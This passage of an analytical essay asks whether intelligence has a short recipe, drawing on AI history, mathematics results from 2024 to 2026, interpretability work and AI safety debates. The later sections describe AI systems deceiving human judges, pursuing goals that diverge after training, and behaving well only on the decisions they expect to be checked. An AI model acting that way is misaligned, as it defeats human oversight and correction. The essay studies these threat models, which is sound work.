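Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably accumulated from separate innovations, perhaps 20, and the genome has plenty of room for them. Byrnes answered that this doesn't affect his claim, because a copy of the brain may do nothing impressive until nearly all the essential parts are in place. Someone else compared this to a steam engine, which engineers developed from cruder machines that worked, though a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last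 piece is in.

A third objection is that we may already know roughly what the cortex does. One commenter, who had modelled deeper parts of the brain, thought that the cortex builds a large predictive model of the world, roughly as language models do. If so, the important missing pieces would lie below the cortex. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, also thinks the cortex's learning method is within reach. He requires any account of it to approximate a powerful general learning algorithm, use known brain circuits, and explain in detail how each mechanism works.

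None of this determines the length of the program. If there are 20 innovations and each takes 1,000 lines of code, the program would be 20,000 lines long. That is 200 times as long as the 100-line definition of an ideal learner, but only about 1/75 of what the preserved part of the genome could hold.

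## Does the record of AI show general methods beating special ones?

AI researchers have long disagreed about how much human knowledge to build into their programs. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward, reviewed 70 years of this disagreement in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded that general methods able to use ever more computing power win in the end, "and by a large margin". Building in human knowledge of a subject always helps at first, he argued, and it pleases the researcher. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and programs full of human knowledge tend to be worse at using more of it.

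In 1997 a machine that relied on deep search beat the world chess champion, dismaying researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entries that used programmed knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. Early vision researchers wrote programs to look for edges and cylinders, whereas modern neural networks learn what to look for.

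Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wanted designers to build in only the methods that can find such contents, chiefly search and learning. He made no claim about how long those methods are, so a general method that needed a million lines of code would fit his view but not the short-recipe view. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, separates adding resources from preferring simple models, and credits the recent success of language models to added resources.

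### Exceptions in the history

IBM's Deep Blue, the chess machine of 1997, contained a good deal of chess knowledge. It evaluated positions by recognising about 8,000 patterns, on chips that IBM had designed for the game. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that modern vision networks contain human knowledge too. Their designers built in convolution, which applies the same small detector everywhere in a picture, because they knew that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. Brooks is right, but convolution takes only a few lines of code and works for pictures of anything. The history fits a milder lesson than Sutton's, that as computing gets cheaper, researchers can build in less knowledge, and what they still build in is more general.

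Games after 1997 give mixed evidence. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat a Go champion in 2016, learned from human games and then from playing against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and beat that version by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero then used one learning program for Go, chess and shogi, and beat Stockfish, the leading specialist chess program. But in 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its highly specialised search, and the program has won most of the main computer championships since. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also relies heavily on features designed for that task, including a way to compare a protein with its relatives in other species. A specialised program that adopts learning can evidently stay ahead of a general learner for years.

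A special method's lead over general ones is sometimes short. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published a network with only 7 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It scored 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, after training on puzzles of the same type. That put it ahead of several general models thousands of times its size. Thirteen months later OpenAI's general model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent.

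### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics allows a closer comparison, because specialist and general systems have attempted the same exam in successive years. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialist systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Live Science reports that together they solved four of the six problems, after people had translated the problems into formal language. The systems took several days, while contestants have a limit of four and a half hours. They solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

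A year later several AI models solved five of the six problems, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts. The entries from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were language models that read the problems in English and wrote proofs in English within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI's researchers said they had used no method specific to the contest. Google DeepMind had given its Gemini model a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems, but the same type of model could also write software or summarise a novel, which AlphaGeometry 2 could not.

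In 2026 general models moved on to unsolved problems. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing. In September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI had heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, and had set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents found this proof in about 88 hours, according to a passage quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

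In October the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. One paper extends the result McCarthy cited about equations and whole numbers to fractions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6 per cent of those it tried. Only 21 per cent of the results are counterexamples, which suggests that the model did more than search for cases that break a rule.

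OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* cites the company as saying that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. That would mean people gave very little help, but OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much advice the other prompts contained.

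The most famous result needed more help. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) records that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. In a letter reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (thezvi), Alpöge says he had two quite different ideas to combine in a simplified setting. He guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem, and Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof draws on an enormous range of existing mathematics.

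djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months. General models clearly beat the specialist systems that came before them in mathematics. But mathematics has an advantage that many subjects lack, since a computer can often check whether an answer is right. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed what that makes possible. It trained a language model on problems with checkable answers, rewarding it only for right answers in the right format, and the model's score on a hard American mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, they cover a huge class of problems, but McCarthy's barometer question isn't obviously in it.

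### What people still supply

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that people do most of the work credited to AI. He lists 17 human contributions, including the training data, the number of layers and the prompt, but only one by the machine, which is adjusting its parameters.

Roitblat illustrates what he thinks is missing with an old puzzle. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver must try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. A computer could try arrangement after arrangement, but a person may notice that every domino covers one black square and one red one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 30 squares of that colour remain and 32 of the other, and no arrangement can work. The same idea applies to a board of any size. Roitblat expected language models to repeat insights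 like this from the web but never to solve such a problem without a published answer. The proofs of 2026 show that he was wrong.

His list is harder to dismiss. Most of the items on it, such as the number of layers, are single numbers or short formulas, which add almost nothing to the length of a recipe even if people took decades to find them. Training data and human feedback are the important exceptions. To train GPT-3, OpenAI started with about 45 terabytes of web text and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 per cent. The filter favoured pages similar to ones people had recommended to each other. Part of such a model's ability may therefore come from the selection of its training text, just as part of a brain's ability may come from what a child is taught.

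People also adapt the test to the model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions, and when it appeared in March 2026 the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent in the standard one, so almost 30 points came from something other than the model. An adapted set-up might just let a model keep its notes between moves, or it might include advice on how such games usually work. Only the advice would count as special knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent in the standard set-up, so most of the progress since March didn't depend on the adaptation.

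Researchers have also studied whether better training methods come from a few big ideas or many small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better algorithms reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They tested some innovations by removing them one at a time from small models, and found that together these accounted for a factor of less than 10. From published work, they estimated that other innovations added less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage was modest in small models but grew with the amount of computing.

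Many small changes can also add up to a large gain. In one public contest, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard fastest on the same eight-chip machine. The best time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 3 minutes a year later, over about 20 records, most of which combined small changes. Minsky would have recognised this kind of progress. But each change takes only a few lines of code, so a hundred of them would still fit in a short program.

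### Two hundred lines and 350 gigabytes

In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published microgpt, which trains and runs a tiny language model in 200 lines of Python. It uses no outside library, whereas the 280-character vision model relies on PyTorch for most of its code. The model has about 4,000 parameters and learns from 32,000 names to generate new ones. In a note at the top of the program, Karpathy calls it "the complete algorithm" and adds, "Everything else is just efficiency."

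The method is essentially the one behind GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, or 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The table compares the lengths involved, counting 40 characters to a line of code:

| Item | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| microgpt, 200 lines | 64,000 |
| llm.c, a fast training program of about 5,000 lines | 1.6 million |
| Preserved part of the human genome | 500 million |
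| GPT-3's parameters | 2.8 trillion |
| Filtered web text for GPT-3 | 4.6 trillion |

GPT-3's parameters take up more than 40 million times as much space as microgpt. This doesn't make the recipe long, just as the table of letter counts didn't, because nearly all of the extra size came from the training text. Training also uses random numbers, but a short program can generate random-looking ones.

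But efficiency can't be ignored, because the claim is that a short *efficient* program exists. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetical operations. If microgpt's plain Python managed a million a second, the training would take ten billion years. Karpathy's earlier program llm.c gives a better idea of how much code a fast program needs. In 2024 it trained the largest version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in 24 hours on a single eight-chip machine. It has about 25 times as many lines as microgpt and relies on Nvidia's libraries for multiplying tables of numbers. The leading companies keep their training code secret, but it must be longer still, since it has to coordinate many thousands of chips and recover when some of them fail.

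So a program of a few thousand lines can train a language model on existing hardware. GPT-2 reasoned poorly, but later models improved largely through more data, more computing and training by reward, which is also a fairly short procedure. This is the best evidence so far that a short, efficient program for good reasoning exists.

The evidence has one serious gap, because language models learn from text that people wrote, which is full of arguments, proofs and corrected mistakes. A short program that learns to reason from billions of examples of reasoning might not discover how to reason without them. AlphaZero needed no human examples, but it had the exact rules of its games and could play them millions of times. Nobody has trained a system to do mathematics at a comparable level from the axioms alone.

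### One reasoner or many tricks?

A model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its size, training data and computing power grow. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, observe that researchers interpret this trend in opposite ways. Some think models are approaching a universal algorithm for intelligence, while others see improvement on a collection of separate tests and compare intelligence to animal navigation. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of distances and directions, a method that suits a landscape without features but would work badly in a forest. The trend fits both interpretations, because a growing collection of tricks could also lower the average error smoothly.

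Looking inside the models is more informative. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and the model combines the two to get 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also helps the model predict the year a numbered journal volume was published, so the feature serves more than one purpose.

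Other studies of arithmetic give mixed evidence. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several models rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as an answer between 150 and 180. No single neuron does the sum, but many together make the right answer the most likely one. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found a tidier method in the models they studied, which represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and add them partly by rotation, much as a clock hand that moves 5 hours on from 9 arrives at 2. The two findings may describe the same process at different levels, since a tidy method could be built from many simple heuristics.

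Research mathematics also seems to draw on a large stock of reusable tricks. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer found a favourite technique of his in two of OpenAI's October solutions, on problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces one kind of geometrical space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The technique itself is learned knowledge, but recognising that it applies to two such different problems looks more like a general ability. The finished proofs don't show how the model did this.

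In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. If so, researchers can label most of the neurons, but the labels don't show whether a small mechanism coordinates them. Anthropic's interpretability team has put that larger question aside for now. Jack Lindsey announced the team's new priorities on 3 December 2026. He wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety tools that could be useful within 18 months, such as ones that translate a model's internal activity into text.

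Sutton expected a simple learning method to produce complicated contents, so if a trained model turns out to be mostly tricks, that won't count against a short learning program. But it would weaken the hope of finding a short recipe for reasoning inside a trained model.

### Networks trained on random programs

Instead of text, a network could learn from the sequences that Solomonoff's rule is about. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated random programs for a small universal machine, ran each one for a limited number of steps and trained networks to predict the output, one symbol at a time. They scored the networks by logarithmic loss, and the predictor with the lowest expected loss on such data is the weighted average of all the programs, subject to those limits. They proved that with unlimited data and a powerful enough network, this training leads towards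 Solomonoff's rule as the limits rise. They also proved that the random programs needn't come from fair coin tosses, provided every program has some chance of appearing.

The researchers tested several types of network, and larger ones generally predicted better. Networks trained only on random programs also had some success with two other families of sequences, and again larger ones tended to do better. For one of these families, the researchers could calculate the ideal predictions, and large networks trained directly on that family came close to them.

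In 2025 Peter Bloem extended the approach to real data. Bloem fed random noise through networks with random settings and trained a transformer on the output. The transformer could then predict several kinds of real sequence better than chance before it had seen any, and it learned faster when later trained on real data. This supports the idea that some general knowledge of patterns is useful almost everywhere, which the evidence against taking the no-free-lunch theorems too literally also suggests. But the transformer still needed to train on English text to learn English.

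Nobody can measure how close these networks are to Solomonoff's rule, because no program can calculate the rule's predictions. The researchers could only calculate an upper bound on the rule's loss from the lengths of the programs they had run. A network also does a fixed amount of work for each symbol, while the averaging program's work doubles with every extra bit of program length, so the network has to rely on shortcuts. There may be no good shortcut for sequences made by scrambling a secret number well. Transformers also tended to do badly on sequences longer than those they had trained on, although the guarantee for Solomonoff's rule is most valuable on long sequences.

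### From real hardware to unlimited hardware

A method can outperform every rival tested on real computers and still not dominate its rivals on computers with unlimited power. Dominance is defined over every rival in a stated class and data of any length, but the record of AI includes only the few thousand methods that people have tried. A better method may be too slow to test, or nobody may have thought of it.

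Which method performs best also depends on the amount of computing. In Sutton's examples, specialised methods were ahead until computers got faster. Gundlach and colleagues measured the same effect in the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM as computing increased. The ranking could change again beyond the largest scale anyone has tried. The new 3-SAT algorithms, for example, overtake older ones only on formulas far too large to write down. For the same reason, a method's failure on today's computers doesn't show that it would fail on unlimited hardware. The averaging program would lose to a pocket calculator in any contest people could hold, but it has a proven regret bound. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for a trained language model.

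## What depends on the answer for making AI safe?

AI safety researchers have cared about the length of the recipe for two reasons. If a short program can reason well on real hardware, someone might discover it suddenly, before anyone has prepared for it. But people might also understand such a program well enough to control it.

Salamon and colleagues tied both possibilities to what they called the "intelligibility of intelligence", the extent to which efficient programs for general intelligence follow from simple principles. The more intelligible intelligence is, they argued in 2010, the more we should expect six things. A short ideal rule doesn't imply any of them, and even a short efficient program isn't enough by itself:

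| Forecast | What must also be true, besides a short efficient program |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI comes from a conceptual breakthrough, not from better hardware or accumulated tricks | People can find the program, and hardware isn't the main obstacle |
| It comes without much warning | Incomplete versions of the program work badly |
| Neuroscience leads to brain-inspired AI before anyone can copy a whole brain into a computer | The brain runs on such a program, and studying the brain reveals it |
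| Superhuman AI has a large advantage over people in designing better AI | Much better programs exist, and AI can find them faster than people can |
| Progress past the human level is rather sudden | Better programs don't have to wait for more chips, data or experiments |
| People may be able to build AI far above the human level that is demonstrably safe | People understand the program and what it learns, and can choose its goals |

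The evidence they reviewed was mixed. The scientific method, a simple idea, made societies much more capable, but so did special-purpose inventions such as potato farming and Arabic numerals. AI had advanced partly through general methods and partly through tricks like PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages. They concluded only that the results "weakly suggest" that AI design is fairly intelligible, and that progress may therefore be rather abrupt.

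If intelligence proved less intelligible, they expected AI systems to be black boxes, whose inner workings nobody understands. Language models fit neither case neatly. A program of a few thousand lines can train one, but the trained model is a black box. The last forecast can fail even if the learning program is short, because safety also depends on what the model has learned.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

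Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, began by denying that intelligence has a simple basis. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he described it as the expression of "a complex set of principles". Borrowing from Cosmides and Tooby, he compared the parts of a mind to organs. An animal needs a heart to chase prey, even though the heart isn't a tool for chasing prey. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that a single idea such as logic or parallel processing would explain everything. He wrote that knowing a bicycle consists of atoms doesn't tell anyone how to build one.

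He already thought that even a primitive AI, once all its parts worked together, could use its intelligence to build more of itself. So his expectation of self-improving AI didn't originally depend on a simple core.

By 2008 Yudkowsky had changed his mind. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, he called his earlier disbelief in mathematical laws of intelligence "my best and worst mistake". A textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes had persuaded him that the rules of probability are laws, and that anyone who approximates them does worse than the ideal, even if the approximation is unavoidable. He threw out his designs for a safe AI because they had only seemed like good ideas. In 2011 he listed some simple principles, including Solomonoff's prior and the rule of choosing the action with the best expected outcome. He said short programs could follow them, given unlimited computing power. These ideal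 rules don't contradict his 2002 view, because the shortest efficient program could still be very long.

Yudkowsky went further in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated thinking machines work, and why people could walk on the Moon although evolution never prepared them for it. In his view, alignment, or getting an AI to pursue what people want, has no such core. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, and training can reduce those errors. But many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training and very different behaviour later. For example, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people invented contraception. Yudkowsky concluded that once an AI's abilities start to work in new situations, they will extend further than its alignment. He also expected that rapid gains in ability would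 break many safety measures at about the same time.

AIXI's formula illustrates part of this argument by showing that a short recipe for reasoning needn't specify what to want. But the argument doesn't require the recipe to be short. If training produced a few dozen fairly general methods, they could also work in new situations while leaving the system's goals uncertain.

Goals also don't have to be simple for a machine to learn them. English spelling has no very short description, but a program can learn it by repeatedly checking its guesses against text. It matters more whether people can correct an AI's goals as reliably. Yudkowsky thinks they can't, because human judges make systematic mistakes and a capable AI could deceive them. He may be right, but his claim is about human feedback, so learning whether good reasoning has a short recipe wouldn't settle it.

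In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can probably come to understand intelligence. They reason that much the same genes that built brains for chipping handaxes also built the brains that invented nuclear reactors, so those brains must exploit some pattern that recurs across very different tasks. They compare intelligence to fire, which scientists understand even though nobody can predict where each ember will land.

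They accept that a language model may have no short, complete description, because the same behaviour could come from a thousand places inside it. They also point out that engineers fully understand Deep Blue. But Deep Blue recognised thousands of chess patterns, so a system doesn't need a short description for people to understand it.

According to the supplement, the book's main argument doesn't depend on the answer, since an AI that nobody could ever understand might still kill everyone. The answer does affect what people should do next if they stop the race to build superhuman AI. If they can understand intelligence, they might eventually learn how to align such a system by developing a mature science of intelligence.

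### Would progress be sudden?

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence for sudden progress is the difference between people and chimpanzees. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, he notes that the two species share about 95 per cent of their DNA. He thinks this "lightly suggests" a threshold, as in a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear.

Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a simple change that greatly improved this ability could go unused for a long time. AI developers, by contrast, are always looking for changes that make their systems more useful. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021 without settling it. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps* pointed out that simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at building up a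 culture very probably exist, since humans evolved. The crux, according to the commenter, is whether AI developers would overlook comparable changes until late.

So a short program isn't enough for a sudden jump. Developers would also have to overlook some simple change for a long time, or the change would have to have little effect until everything else was in place. The transformer was a simple change with large effects, but developers didn't overlook it for long, and its advantage over older networks grew gradually with computing power.

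The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, has a more basic objection. He thinks "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which uses many separate parts. A system with broad abilities would then need thousands of good parts, and one project could hardly improve them all faster than the rest of the world. Hanson compares expecting one project to do this to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry will involve iron and coal, and imagining that a single blacksmith could forge it.

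In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that academic subjects often get reduced to simple essences, while organisms and industries advance through "lots of little things". He expects intelligence to be more like an industry. In *Foom Update*, he granted that design substantially influenced the performance of recent AI systems, though perhaps no more than in most earlier systems. *What are reasonable AI fears* quotes his 2023 estimate that the chance of one AI secretly outgrowing its owners is much less than one per cent. This would require an advance that is unusually large, improves a broad range of abilities and stays secret for a long time, and each of these is rare.

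Hanson's argument works only if the shortest efficient program is long, or at least has many parts that people have to improve separately. The success of general language models counts against this, because a short training program can improve thousands of abilities at once. His doubts that a single project would leave the others behind have held up better. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic published their subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT in the same month. But progress can be very fast even if no project gets far ahead, as the recent results in mathematics show.

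In 2023 Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, offered a different argument for a sudden change, based on universal machines. A computer either can run every program or it can't, and Ruthenis thinks general intelligence has a similar threshold. A mind above the threshold can model anything, however unfamiliar, and use the model to make plans, while a mind below it has only a stock of known methods, which may be very large. If this is right, safety tests on systems below the threshold would be weak evidence about systems above it, because a system that could invent new mathematics could also invent new ways of deceiving people.

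One commenter answered that the threshold for universal machines is so low that even a computer with a single type of instruction can pass it. Engineers built universal machines decades ago without creating intelligence. Ruthenis replied that a mind also needs a general method of planning. The commenter pointed out that AIXI has one, but practical approximations to it haven't led to comparable gains in performance. The analogy has the same weakness as Deutsch's argument about human reasoning, because a machine that can run every method may still run a poor one.

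Ruthenis also thought language models were still below the threshold, citing their lack of scientific breakthroughs as evidence. General models have since solved dozens of well-known open problems. They may have crossed the threshold, but if so, the change was less abrupt than the argument suggests. Or breakthroughs may not require crossing it, which would make the threshold less important. Ruthenis had warned that people might not recognise a weak general intelligence, which makes the claim hard to test.

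### Taylor's argument for a theory of reasoning

In the 2010s MIRI worked on what it called highly reliable agent design. It wanted a theory of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, and logical induction was one of the results. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that its researcher Jessica Taylor had written up the main reasons for this work.

Taylor distinguished two kinds of reasoning in an AI system. The designers understand the top-level reasoning. It may produce further reasoning, in subsystems, that they don't understand. AlphaGo's designers understood how it searched through possible moves and how it trained, but not how its trained network judged a position. In Solomonoff prediction, the weighted average is the top level, and the scheming beings of the malign-prior argument do their reasoning in a subsystem. Taylor's argument has five steps:

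1. The first AI systems able to change the world's future decisively will be good at choosing actions by predicting their consequences.
2. If AI research continues on its usual path, the top-level reasoning won't have this ability.
3. The ability will therefore appear in subsystems that the designers don't understand.
4. Reasoning that appears there will probably come with a more or less random goal, which won't match human interests.
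5. The first such systems will therefore pursue the wrong goals and cause a catastrophe.

MIRI hoped to change the second step by discovering a simple core of good reasoning and getting developers to build AI around it. This plan depends on the strongest version of the short-recipe claim, because people would have to find an efficient program and understand why it works. Taylor acknowledged that designers would still have to give the system the right goal, and that nobody had clearly shown that problems such as decision theory were the right place to look for the core.

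One commenter asked what the first step adds to the argument for danger, since a system that reasons about consequences clumsily or narrowly could also end up with a bad goal. If the commenter is right, that argument doesn't depend on whether a short recipe for good reasoning exists, although MIRI's proposed solution does.

Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought that good reasoning about consequences has a low description length, and that people who understand it could design systems where it happens in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He explained in the comments that he wasn't claiming developers need to understand this core to build a capable AI. He would have worried less if they had to, because whoever built such an AI would then understand how it reasoned. Taylor asked whether the short core must at least be present somewhere in any highly capable system. Soares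 found this plausible for designs that people could reach, but said his argument didn't depend on it.

Companies built language models without a theory of good reasoning, which supports part of what Soares said. We don't yet know whether such a theory would have led to equally capable systems that are easier to understand. Such a system might also be slower or more expensive than a black box, which would give companies a reason not to use it.

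Another commenter agreed that subsystems would become smarter than the top level but thought they would be "a pile of hacks" with no simple, complete description. They would win because they could improve AI programs quickly without finding a simple core. A short learning program could still produce such subsystems, because the hacks could all be learned knowledge. But if the commenter is right, that is a problem for MIRI's approach, because a theory of ideal reasoning might explain very little about these subsystems.

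### Is reasoning like momentum or like fitness?

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls MIRI's research one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo traced his doubts about it to his disagreement with a mindset he named "realism about rationality". Realists about rationality think intelligence is more like momentum, which physicists can define with a short equation and prove theorems about. Ngo thinks it is more like fitness, an organism's success in leaving descendants. Biologists rely on fitness as much as physicists rely on momentum, but no simple equation gives the fitness of a particular organism, because it depends on the organism's entire body, its genes and its surroundings.

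Ngo doesn't count AIXI as a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, because it relies on brute force. By the same reasoning, he wouldn't call physics a simple and powerful description of biology, although every organism obeys the laws of physics. So he can accept that a short ideal rule exists and still reject realism about rationality.

In 2020 he restated the disagreement, writing that what matters is how much we can learn about the AI systems we are worried about from the extreme case of unlimited intelligence. Some useful concepts stop making sense at the extreme. For instance, fitness is a useful concept, but "perfect fitness" may not mean anything.

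The extreme case makes sense for prediction, because the regret bound specifies what Solomonoff's rule achieves. Ngo's argument is stronger for action, where AIXI has no comparable guarantee. He also has a point about practical systems, because we may learn little about a trained network's shortcuts from a rule that ignores how much computation it needs.

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied that his position was closer to the fitness side, but that this hardly mattered. He pointed out that biologists benefited greatly from the theory of evolution, even though nobody can calculate an organism's fitness from a simple equation. He also saw logical induction as a step away from perfect rationality, since it describes reasoners that can't finish every calculation.

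Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that an imprecise theory could help engineers much. Programmers can write "x + y" without thinking about circuits, because the layers below almost always behave exactly as expected. This precision lets people stack enough layers to build a search engine. An imprecise theory can still support conclusions about things close to it. The theory of evolution, for example, explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. But Shah thought, with little confidence, that advanced AI would be at least two layers above MIRI's theories and that errors would build up between them.

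Daniel Filan, who took part in the same discussion, answered that people use imprecise theories of management and government to build companies and states that work fairly well. He also pointed out that computers work even though transistors sometimes fail, because engineers designed the layers above to tolerate failures. This is a good reply if the theory's errors have known limits, but nobody has such limits for a theory of reasoning applied to trained networks. Shah could be right even if a short efficient program exists, because a safety engineer needs a theory that makes accurate predictions about the system in use.

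The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy defends a mathematical theory by comparing it to complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Engineers can't use complexity theory to work out exactly what program to write, but cryptographers can use it to learn what kinds of guarantee are possible. Kosoy thinks the risk from AI also has a very general source, which is that a system that pushes hard towards an imperfect measure of what people want will tend to find cases where the measure is wrong. This can happen on any hardware, so the theory that addresses it should be general too.

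One commenter objected that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they improve. For multiplying matrices, for example, the usual method is simple, Strassen's faster one is less so, and the fastest known methods are very complicated. Kosoy thought that a fairly simple program might come close to the best possible speed, or that better programs might keep getting longer and harder to find. Either could also be true of intelligence. In the second case, human-level AI would probably take longer, because the brain is the product of an enormous amount of evolutionary search. Mathematicians could study either case.

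Kosoy's position therefore needs a short theory about programs that reason well, but the programs can be long. This is one of the more defensible uses of the short-recipe view, though it promises less than a working design. Many guarantees in complexity theory also depend on unproved assumptions that can turn out to be false, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the value of MIRI's research. If the theory reached maturity and researchers did relatively little other alignment work, Dewey gave it about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping developers build aligned AI in time. Dewey lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for other approaches. Dewey knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, although two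 accomplished researchers had said that AIXI inspired their work.

### Making messy systems safe

The main alternative Dewey had in mind was close to Christiano's approach. Christiano thought developers might build human-level AI with familiar methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He therefore looked for ways to align whatever they built, even if nobody could describe its reasoning. His programme doesn't depend on any version of the short-recipe claim.

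One of its ideas is that people can check a few decisions very carefully. An AI that makes one decision a second makes 28,800 in an eight-hour day. A person could spend that day examining one of them, chosen at random, and the AI would learn from the verdict. Other AI systems could help, so the person could judge decisions too difficult to judge alone. The newly trained system could then help check an even more capable one.

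For this to work, the AI has to behave as well in the 28,799 decisions that nobody checks as in the one that somebody checks. A single unchecked decision could do permanent harm, and an AI that could tell which decisions people were likely to check might behave well only in those.

Christiano's strategy was to alternate between looking for a solution and looking for a fundamental reason why none could exist. Even finding a clear obstacle would help, because it would show developers that they had to cooperate to avoid building unsafe systems. In Taylor's account, Christiano and MIRI agreed that simple rules of reasoning can work far beyond the tasks where anyone can check the answers, as when scientists draw conclusions about distant galaxies. A search for programs that do well on small tasks might find such rules, but it might also find a system that uses them to pursue the wrong goals.

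Taylor thought that if Christiano's approach failed, it would probably be because finding one good design is much easier than finding a method that can align every design. Wei Dai, who has written about alignment for many years, was more pessimistic than either side. He expected aligned AI to take more resources to design, maintain and protect than AI with a simple goal, because human values are complicated. A short recipe for reasoning wouldn't remove this disadvantage.
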